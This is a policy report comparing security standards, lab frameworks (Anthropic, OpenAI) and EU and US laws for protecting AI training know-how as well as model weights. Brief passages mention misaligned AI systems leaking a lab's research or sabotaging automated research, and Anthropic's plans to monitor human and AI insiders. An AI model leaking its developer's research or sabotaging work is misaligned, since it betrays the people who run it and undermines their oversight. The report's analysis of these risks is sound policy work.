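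At ISL3, a researcher can no longer use a personal laptop or plug in a USB drive, may be unable to take a screenshot of a result, and has to lock up notebooks and clear whiteboards. Unfamiliar code from the internet has to go into a separate environment first, which matters in a field where people constantly try out each other's public code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare these constraints with what defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already accept, and they think a normal company structure could accommodate them. The comparison shows that ISL3 is possible, but it is weaker evidence on whether an AI laboratory could keep its pace of research, because a defence contractor usually works to a specification agreed in advance.

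#### ISL4: defence against state agencies

ISL4 is for a company that expects to be targeted by a well-funded intelligence operation. The most sensitive workloads run on networks with no connection to the public internet, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and no one can open the most sensitive material alone. The company shields important rooms against radio signals and holds its most sensitive discussions in soundproofed rooms. It replaces hardware frequently and has an independent party check the hardware's supply chain.

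Restrictions now extend beyond the office. Employees need approval for foreign travel, and the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media that may touch on sensitive work. Those with access to the most sensitive insights report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Staff can connect remotely only from a few approved office locations, and guards may search their bags on the way out of secure areas. The company also correlates building entries, travel and communications to look for signs of an insider threat.

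Two ISL4 measures would interfere with research. Developers working on sensitive insights may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. A frontier developer can run its own assistant internally, but must then prevent it from carrying information between compartments. The company may also circulate "canary" versions of a recipe, each with a slightly different detail, so that a leaked copy identifies the person or group it came from. Canaries are easy to produce, but a small change in a training setting can affect an expensive run, so the company has to make sure researchers don't act on the false detail.

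#### ISL5: defence against a top state's priority operation

At ISL5, the most valuable insights stay inside isolated facilities built to the standard that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive information. Staff may not work on insights remotely and may discuss the work only in approved places. Those in the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one compartment at a time, and the company may require some of them to live on site. The company buys equipment for different compartments from separate suppliers so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose everything. It allows no exceptions, even when a system has failed.

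Only people cleared under one country's system can access specific insights, which are not routinely shared with foreign staff. A company that recruits researchers internationally would have to exclude some of them from its most important work, possibly including the people who developed the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how many researchers would leave as a result, even though the level is supposed to prevent leaks through departing researchers.

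### Government help and long lead times

The first three levels do not require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need a partnership with the national security community for ISL4 and ISL5. The reason is clearest for ISL5. A private company cannot grant a government clearance, and an isolated facility may need official accreditation as well as specialised construction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which ISL4 measures require government help, which agency would provide it, or under what legal authority.

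RAND advises any company that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start on buildings, personnel programmes and supplier checks now. For ISL5, the facilities alone can take years. But many insights lose their value quickly. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 23-fold in three years, and few training recipes that exist when construction starts would still be worth guarding when it ends. A company would therefore have to justify the building by the research it expects to do there later, which is much harder to value than a recipe it already has.

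### Choosing different levels for weights and insights

The scheme allows a company to pair WSL4 for its weights with ISL2 for its insights. The weights would then be in isolated storage, while the training recipe could be on a researcher's encrypted laptop at home. Some WSL4 measures, notably staff vetting and the insider threat programme, would also help protect the recipe, but its own protection would be at the level meant to stop a lone professional attacker. A state agency that mainly wants to learn how to build the next model could ignore the weight server.

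A high insight level combined with a lower weight level is harder to justify under the scheme's rules. Each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level by default, so a company at ISL4 should already have the WSL4 measures in place. This also makes practical sense because stolen weights can reveal techniques. RAND also says, more loosely, that a company needs an "appropriate" weight level, which leaves room for exceptions. For example, a company with one secret method and no valuable models would gain little from the full set of weight controls.

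Insights move too easily between environments for the 2024 report's list of five environments to work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organised their measures around attack vectors and the properties of an insight. Keeping weights on servers removes a whole class of attacks on laptops. That simple rule doesn't work for insights, and the extra measures make up for its loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that insights can be completely isolated at any level.

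### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

Experts strongly agreed that a company cannot protect algorithmic insights without compartmentalizing them, and that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main risks. As in 2024, they also largely agreed on what belongs in the two lowest security levels.

Participants' views on physical protection differed by profession. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against a state. The difference seems to come from experience, because people who have seen state espionage operations often cannot describe them in public. People trained in secure facilities may also overestimate how often attackers use the methods those facilities were built to stop. Publishing the ratings by profession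 would have helped readers judge the size of the split.

The other dispute among participants concerned productivity. Neither side denied that the threat was real or that strong security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, which depends on how valuable the particular insight is. The framework cannot settle the question because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the harm from any particular theft.

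### What the framework leaves out

RAND made that choice deliberately. It takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret and which they should publish, and it regards the wider effects of spreading AI techniques as highly contested. Two companies could therefore both report reaching ISL3 while one protects its entire training process and the other a single document.

The authors also do not rank the measures within a level, so a security team gets no advice on which of the 37 additions at ISL3 to adopt first. The experts' ratings might have provided a rough order, but the authors did not publish them. They describe each level as the centre of a range of expert opinion and allow that a different mix of measures could be equally good, so the levels are not a compliance standard.

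The definition of an insight excludes raw datasets, so the scheme does not cover a collection of expert answers that a company has paid for, even if it cost more than the method used to train on it. The scheme covers tampering only where it helps a thief. The coverage is as follows, using the same marks as for the earlier standards.

| Asset | RAND's 2026 insight levels |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Explicit, through the underlying weight level |
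| Training code | Explicit where it puts an insight into practice, otherwise incidental |
| Training data | Explicit for methods of building it, incidental for the data itself |
| Written insights and research plans | Explicit, with future research directions given as an example of a separate compartment |
| Know-how in people's heads | Explicit, through agreements, training, exit procedures and, at the top levels, limits on travel and contact |

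The last row is the largest advance on the 2024 levels and the SL5 draft, both of which protect that knowledge only incidentally. It also assumes that the knowledge is in people's heads. The coding scheme for the expert discussions has a category for AI systems that leak insights because they are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), but none of the 44 vectors covers this case. An AI system that runs experiments inside a laboratory may read more of the laboratory's research than any employee, and a travel ban or non-disclosure agreement has no effect on it. Access limits and data-flow monitoring would still apply, but most of the personnel measures were written for human staff.

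## What developers' published commitments cover

RAND's security levels are voluntary. AI developers make most of their public promises about security in safety frameworks, which link dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the companies intend to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to secure their model weights. Neither makes a binding promise specifically about the theft of training techniques or research plans, although Anthropic once published a plan that came close to doing so.

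### Where the weight-centred wording came from

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to treat weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to people whose jobs required it, and to guard against insider threats to them as carefully as they did for their most valuable trade secrets. That comparison suggests the drafters assumed companies already protected their know-how and worried that they might protect weights less.

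Anthropic's own proposals at the time were broader. *Frontier model security* called for extending the US government's secure software development framework to AI model development, and for requiring two people for sensitive actions. These measures apply to training code as well as weights, though they protect better against tampering than against leaks. Later that year, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. The heading of Anthropic's answer on security was *Security controls including securing model weights*, which includes weights as one part of a larger subject.

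The narrower wording lasted through the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies repeated the White House clause on weights almost word for word. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many companies therefore wrote their frameworks under a pledge whose cybersecurity clause dealt only with weights. OpenAI had already used similar terms in the 2023 test version of its first framework, where it promised to match security to a model's level of risk "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning the unauthorised copying of a model out of the company.

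*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Eleven of the policies address weight security. This count doesn't show what those companies promise about other assets, such as training code, so the coverage marks below apply only to Anthropic and OpenAI.

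### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. So an unmet security requirement could, at least on paper, stop the company's main business.

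Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and made the security requirements less prescriptive. The change log in the 2026 version records that the company also dropped a promise to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level against distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on a model's answers. Anthropic's reason was that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection.

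On the same day, Anthropic published a description of the safeguards it planned for the next level, ASL-3, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates. The security part has seventeen items. Most are ordinary company security, such as patching laptops and checking outside software, and one is specifically about access to weights. But two items also cover know-how:

- Anthropic planned several clearance levels and detailed permissions for each role to control access to sensitive assets, "including training techniques and hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each example adjusts the model. The company also planned to divide assets into compartments by type, to reduce the damage a single insider or intruder could do.
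- Anthropic planned to monitor access to "model weights and high value IP", partly by hand and partly with automated alerts.

A third item, regular sweeps of offices for listening devices, would protect researchers' conversations. These measures are close to what RAND put in its third and fourth insight levels 21 months later. However, Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding. The binding requirement was that the company be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights, and it could have met this without building any compartments for training techniques.

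The ASL-3 standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The next important change came in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and also excluded sophisticated insiders working only for themselves. Anthropic explained that its concern about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, a likelier route to that than theft, which only a few employees would be capable of anyway. For automated AI research, its concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

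This reasoning is sound for the threats Anthropic had in mind, but it only covers the theft of a model. It leaves out the case of an employee who quits and takes a training recipe, because the standard did not protect recipes. Anthropic could therefore accept a weaker defence against its most capable insiders without considering what they knew.

Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. The security aim stated in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is again to keep the weights from being "illicitly obtained". According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company was using more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One that it singled out as unusual was a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. As the earlier calculation showed, such a limit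 can delay the theft of weights by months but the theft of a written recipe by less than a second.

Critics questioned whether Anthropic had met even the standard for weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but such a team could be working inside one of its hosts, and the post argues that Anthropic probably could not stop it. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied to the post. The argument applies equally to training code and data, which also have to be on the host's machines during a training run, but Anthropic had made no promise to protect those from theft.

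### Version 3: plans, goals and recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, arguing that risk depends on the whole industry and that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own.

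Anthropic keeps its more detailed goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress publicly. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that little in the policy can still bind the company, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. Anthropic does still commit to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which keeps a minimum in place for weights. There was never a binding minimum for know-how, so the rewritten policy did not remove one.

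Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends security measures for the whole industry at several capability thresholds. It says developers should guard against opportunistic theft of weights once AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Once AI can substitute for the few specialists who can design novel weapons of this kind, security should be "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups. Anthropic recommends about the same level when AI can replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or when automation probably contributes to doubling the pace of AI progress.

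Know-how matters most at this last threshold. Anthropic worries about automated research because it could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. A rival with enough computing power could also use a stolen technique to build its next model sooner. But the recommendation about theft mentions only model weights. Anthropic also recommends strong controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Those controls are meant to stop insiders from modifying models without permission or using unrestricted internal models to cause catastrophic harm, and do not address the disclosure of research.

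Version 3.4 does mention training methods in its rules on publication. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may redact "technical details of our models and training methodologies" to protect its intellectual property. This counts as explicit coverage because the policy names the asset and protects it. But the protection only controls what Anthropic itself publishes, and doesn't guard against thieves or departing employees.

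### Anthropic's current controls and next goals

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic described ten notable security controls. Three of them protect only weights or the systems that hold them:

- limits on the rate of outgoing data
- rules that only approved devices may log in to systems containing weights
- technical blocks on storing weights outside the company's own cloud storage

The other seven are more general, and include hardware login keys, a ban on unapproved software, separated networks and central monitoring. They would also make it harder to steal a code repository or a folder of experiment results. One requires a second person to approve requests for weights "and other sensitive resources". Anthropic doesn't list those resources, so they may or may not include training techniques.

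The report also lists the attackers it treats as out of scope: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill or intent, it covers an engineer who maintains the weight servers but not a researcher who knows the whole training recipe and has no access to weights. Anthropic's defences against the researcher are meant to keep them away from the weights, which they would not need in order to sell the recipe.

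Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. A security blog's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls and broadly the same exclusions. According to the review, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software exploits. Anthropic also expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as distillation. By the same reasoning, better security for weights should make know-how more attractive to attackers, particularly those who want to build their own models.

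The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best guide to where Anthropic's security is heading. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) set two goals that relate to protecting know-how.

Anthropic's broader commitment is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, with the aim of "major hardening" against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." This treats training as something to secure in its own right, though the wording seems to be about tampering at least as much as secrecy. Anthropic also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is before the deadline.

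Anthropic also wants to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It would keep comprehensive central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic could then notice a person or an AI agent reading research unrelated to their task. This goal goes further than RAND's list of attack vectors by including AI insiders. But the records would be very valuable to a thief, so Anthropic would need to protect them at least as well as the most sensitive project they describe.

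A third project, which Anthropic completed and removed from the roadmap's goals in October, was a small prototype of how research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier roadmap entries, shows how the plan changed. In February the candidate projects included a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. By April the company had instead chosen the isolated prototype and a method of verifying which model produced a given output. In May it postponed the first phase of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September to put more people on general hardening, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

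In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the prototype. It had spent most of its effort testing how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had not focused on physical security. These tests matter for know-how because choosing sensibly among RAND's higher insight levels requires an estimate of how much they slow down research. But Anthropic next plans to isolate inference systems, which run finished models. That protects weights, but a training recipe doesn't need to be on those systems.

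### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks with overlapping security clauses. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), lists practices that the company "will require" for models with High capability. These include threat models for "frontier AI model access or misuse", several layers of defence, strong authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The list also limits access to systems and data by job function and "need-to-know". These rules could restrict access to research results as easily as to weights. However, OpenAI doesn't mention techniques or research plans, and it calls the examples illustrative at the start of the appendix that lists them.

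OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in any of them triggers the security controls. In the first two categories, it also triggers safeguards against misuse. In self-improvement, where a model makes OpenAI's own researchers much more productive, security is the only response. The controls are the same for all three categories and are built around access to the model. They have no separate clause about research secrets for self-improvement, even though the model's main output there would be research.

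In 2025, OpenAI had not specified its controls for the higher Critical level, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. OpenAI has since said that it cannot rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. It also said it would introduce security safeguards earlier in development. This could help protect know-how, much of which exists before there is a finished model to steal.

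OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document contains OpenAI's clearest list of protected assets. It describes a security programme that protects critical assets "including model weights, training data, and customer data". Although the list names training data, none of the four example measures is specific to data. Two cover weights or the interfaces to them, and the first uses the word "unreleased", as the White House commitment did in 2023. The other two are screening and monitoring staff, and testing the controls. The word "including" leaves the list of assets open, so OpenAI's full list may well include techniques.

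### Coverage by asset

The table applies the marks used for the RAND and SL5 documents. Quotations are the companies' own words.

| Asset | Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 | Anthropic, roadmap of October 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Explicit: "theft of model weights" | Explicit: "compromise our model weights" | Explicit, as "frontier AI model access" | Explicit: "model weights" |
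| Algorithmic insights | Explicit only for Anthropic's own publications: "training methodologies" | Incidental, through central records | Incidental, through "need-to-know" access | Incidental, through general company security |
| Training code | Incidental, through logs of development work | Incidental, through hardening of "model training" | Incidental, through access limits and code checks | Incidental, through general company security |
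| Training data | Explicit against tampering, incidental against theft | Incidental | Incidental, through limits on access to "systems and data" | Explicit: "training data" |
| Research plans | Incidental, through the same logs | Incidental, through central records | Incidental, through "need-to-know" access | Incidental, through general company security |
| Know-how in people's heads | Incidental, through monitoring of insiders | Incidental, through monitoring of insiders | Incidental, through "need-to-know" access | Incidental, through staff screening and training |

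No cell contains "none", because both companies have company-wide security programmes that protect everything to some extent. Incidental coverage is therefore easy to achieve and indicates little about how strong the protection is. The next table shows which attackers the companies have in mind and how firm their commitments are.

| Document | Attackers it addresses | Attackers left out | Status |
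|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 | From opportunistic thieves up to "top-tier states", depending on the threshold | Companies and states under a credible shared safety regime, for the theft of weights | Commitment to keep ASL-3; recommendation to the industry for RAND SL4 |
| Anthropic, Risk Report of February 2026 | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders | Description of current practice |
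| Anthropic, roadmap of October 2026 | Outsiders and insiders, including AI systems | None named | Dated goals |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | "external and internal adversaries" | None named | Requirement for models with High capability |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "network, device, and personnel risks" | None named | Description of current practice |

OpenAI excludes no attackers, so it appears to promise more than Anthropic, but it doesn't say how well-resourced an attacker its controls are meant to stop. Anthropic's exclusions are specific enough for an outsider to tell that a theft by a foreign intelligence agency would not have broken its standard, while a theft by an ordinary criminal group might have.

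Anthropic's descriptions of its current practices also bind it to some extent. Under version 3.4, the company must keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or track and report noteworthy changes. If Anthropic described in a Risk Report how it protects training techniques, this rule would cover those protections without a change to the policy.

### Why the frameworks concentrate on weights

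The frameworks focus on weights partly because of the White House wording and partly because of how they are structured. Developers start from something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and consider how that ability could reach the wrong person. Someone could misuse the product, or steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. A stolen training technique doesn't immediately give anyone a dangerous model, so starting from a particular model's abilities rarely leads developers to consider that kind of theft.

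RAND reasoned similarly in 2024 when it described the weights as the core of a model's intelligence. But the argument is weaker for companies that expect AI to do their research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for that case, where their concern is how quickly capabilities advance. Algorithmic insights directly affect that speed, so the frameworks' reasoning would justify protecting those insights at these thresholds.

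Anthropic also writes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. On this view, theft is dangerous mainly because the thief might have no safeguards, and commercial loss is a separate matter. That helps explain why the policy does not cover techniques whose value is mostly competitive.

### Whether silence means weak practice

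AI companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their techniques, so a framework that doesn't mention those techniques is weak evidence that a company is careless. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risk and is not meant to be comprehensive. Internal security rules and employment contracts would normally cover commercial secrets, and companies seldom publish either.

In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic intended to divide access to training techniques by role and to monitor who opened its most valuable intellectual property. It had been sharing fully unredacted versions of its Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised them only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company was growing. OpenAI similarly gives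 employees summaries of its test results on request, but withholds some highly sensitive information.

But the evidence doesn't show that either company could stop a determined thief from taking its know-how. Leaving a training method out of a report hides it from readers, but outsiders still don't know how many employees can open the document that describes it. Anthropic's statements about weights are the best indication of the limits. If the company can't yet protect its most closely guarded file against a capable state or an insider with access, it probably can't protect techniques that far more people need for their daily work. Commercial motives may not close this gap, because a company's losses from a leak don't include the harm to everyone else if a hostile state catches up sooner.

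Outsiders also have few ways to check. Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures about once a year, but the reviewers don't judge whether its security works. It has promised a full external review of a Risk Report if its models cross the threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review sooner. It had not done so by the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is, Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten weight controls in that report, so readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses even for weights, the best-documented asset.

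A drawback of Anthropic's tighter rule on Risk Reports is that fewer staff may now see the full text, and the company relies partly on staff to object if a public report leaves out too much. External reviewers would partly make up for this, since they would receive every section with almost nothing removed. They could publish their disagreements with Anthropic, but not its model architecture, costs or model sizes.

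## What laws and official codes cover

Several governments now regulate the largest AI developers directly, making parts of the voluntary safety frameworks legally binding. The binding rules protect model weights. Algorithms and datasets appear mainly in non-binding texts. Only one official draft explicitly covered training know-how, and that passage was removed before the text was finalized.

### The EU AI Act and recital 115

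The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the Union, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. It names no other asset, so it covers techniques, code and data only where securing the model and the machines that hold it also protects them.

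The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it but create no duties, go further. *Recital 115* states that protection "could be facilitated by securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". This covers algorithms and datasets, but "could" leaves the choice to the company. Just before this, the recital lists the harms as leaks, theft and misuse of a model, so it treats securing algorithms as a way of protecting the model.

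The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments published in October 2023, asks developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards. It suggests securing the same four assets, namely weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Its more specific advice, on restricted storage and insider threat programmes, uses only weights as an example. Companies adopt the code voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the reports that participants choose to submit.

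Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

### How training know-how left the EU Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define an "adequate" level of protection. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office therefore wrote a Code of Practice that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

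The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have explicitly covered know-how. It would have required signatories to protect unreleased weights and "unreleased associated assets", meaning any information critical to training a model, "such as algorithmic insights, training data, or training code". The draft also set a minimum security level, RAND's SL3 (now WSL3) or its equivalent.

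The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, dropped both the associated assets and the minimum level.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected assets | Unreleased weights and associated assets | Models, their parameters and their physical infrastructure |
| Minimum level | RAND's SL3 or equivalent | None; each company defines its own "Security Goal" |
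| Attackers | Well-resourced non-state groups, and insiders "from humans or AI systems" | Chosen by the company, but including non-state outsiders and insiders |

The final text gives no reason for the change. Industry commenters on an earlier draft had objected to prescriptive rules for protecting weights and related assets and asked for outcome-based rules, which the final Code comes closer to. But the third draft still included the assets after those comments, so the objection can't be the whole explanation. The drafters may also have had a legal reason. Article 55 mentions only the model and its infrastructure, so a duty to guard a training recipe is harder to justify.

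The dropped passage would have been difficult to apply. It relied on SL3, a level RAND had designed for weights, and it came 16 months before RAND published levels for insights. Companies would have had to decide for themselves what SL3 meant for a training recipe, but the draft would at least have required them to do so and to explain their answer to a regulator.

### What the final Code requires

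The final Code lists 25 security objectives, each with one or more measures. Eleven of the objectives concern access to model parameters, the Code's term for weights. A signatory keeps a register of every device that stores parameters, encrypts the parameters, reviews who can access them at least every six months, and runs background checks on staff who might obtain access.

Only one objective mentions training data, which companies check for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage. No objective mentions algorithms, training code or research plans, although general measures such as multifactor login, intrusion detection and staff integrity tests protect them incidentally. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

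Two of the Code's scope rules make sense for weights but not for know-how. Its security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download, even if researchers are using the exempt model to develop a valuable technique. The commitment also stops applying once a company publishes or securely deletes a model's parameters, even if the recipe behind them is still secret and the company intends to use it again.

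### Research plans that go to the regulator

The Code also requires signatories to share some of their know-how with the AI Office. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must submit a report that describes the model's architecture, training method and data at a high level. The report also describes the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months.

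The company has to provide relevant information about any discovery that materially changes the risks. Samwald and colleagues' examples include new architectures that greatly improve computing efficiency and training techniques that make it easier to spread training across many sites. Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

A regulator needs this information to anticipate dangerous advances. But collecting it gives the AI Office summaries of research from several competing companies, and even a summary can reveal much of a compact idea. The Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, and companies can submit their reports through a secure channel. European law is therefore more explicit about protecting know-how held by the regulator than know-how held by the developer.

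### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the company stops insiders and outsiders from altering or moving its unreleased model weights without permission.

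The clause covers both theft and tampering, but weights are the only asset it names. The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. It requires a company to tell the state about unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results, and it does not cover the loss of a training recipe.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risks, including those from sophisticated attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether their uses were risky. The bill was more demanding than SB 53, but it too covered the model and not the know-how behind it.

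New York's law became weaker in a similar way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and prohibiting the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. She presented the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a common benchmark for the two states.

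Both state laws could be short-lived. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA AI policy database, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws. The proposal had not become law as of July 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Security duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Protect the model and its infrastructure adequately | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
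| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Set a Security Goal, meet the objectives and report | The AI Office | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
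| G7 Hiroshima code | Companies that volunteer | Invest in security controls | Nobody; the OECD collects reports | None |

### Publishing a practice or meeting a level

A duty to publish makes a company's promises visible and, in California, enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If a company's framework says that two people must approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer makes a copy alone, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the framework says only that the company limits access appropriately, the same act might not violate it.

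The law therefore gives companies a reason to write cautiously, particularly about assets it doesn't mention. A company that volunteered details of how it protects training recipes would take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid by staying silent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. Redaction is reasonable, since a full description of a company's defences would help attackers, but it limits what the public can check.

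Publication still lets employees compare a company's promises with what they see at work, and it lets legislators find out whether the usual practice is too weak. But it can't make a company improve poor security that it describes honestly.

A duty to meet a level can do that, but the regulator needs a standard to measure against and the ability to inspect. RAND's 2024 levels were a possible standard for weights, but no equivalent existed for know-how when the European and Californian rules were written. The European Code is a compromise between the two kinds of duty. A signatory has to meet specific objectives, but it chooses which attackers to defend against and must justify that choice to the AI Office.

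Companies can also write one document for both jurisdictions. METR (2025) published a framework template that marks which passages derive from the European Code and which from SB 53. Neither requires a section on protecting training techniques, so a company that does only what they require will probably leave it out. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide, in which case the omission could spread.

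### US federal orders and the September accord

The US government has encouraged AI companies to protect their research but has not imposed a general duty to do so. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies help developers protect their innovations from hackers and insider threats. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, which would apply to developers only as contractors.

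Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it federal policy to protect "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". By this report's criteria, the order does not cover know-how, because it attaches no measure to that aim and requires nothing of companies to achieve it. Most of the order is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure, and finding software vulnerabilities.

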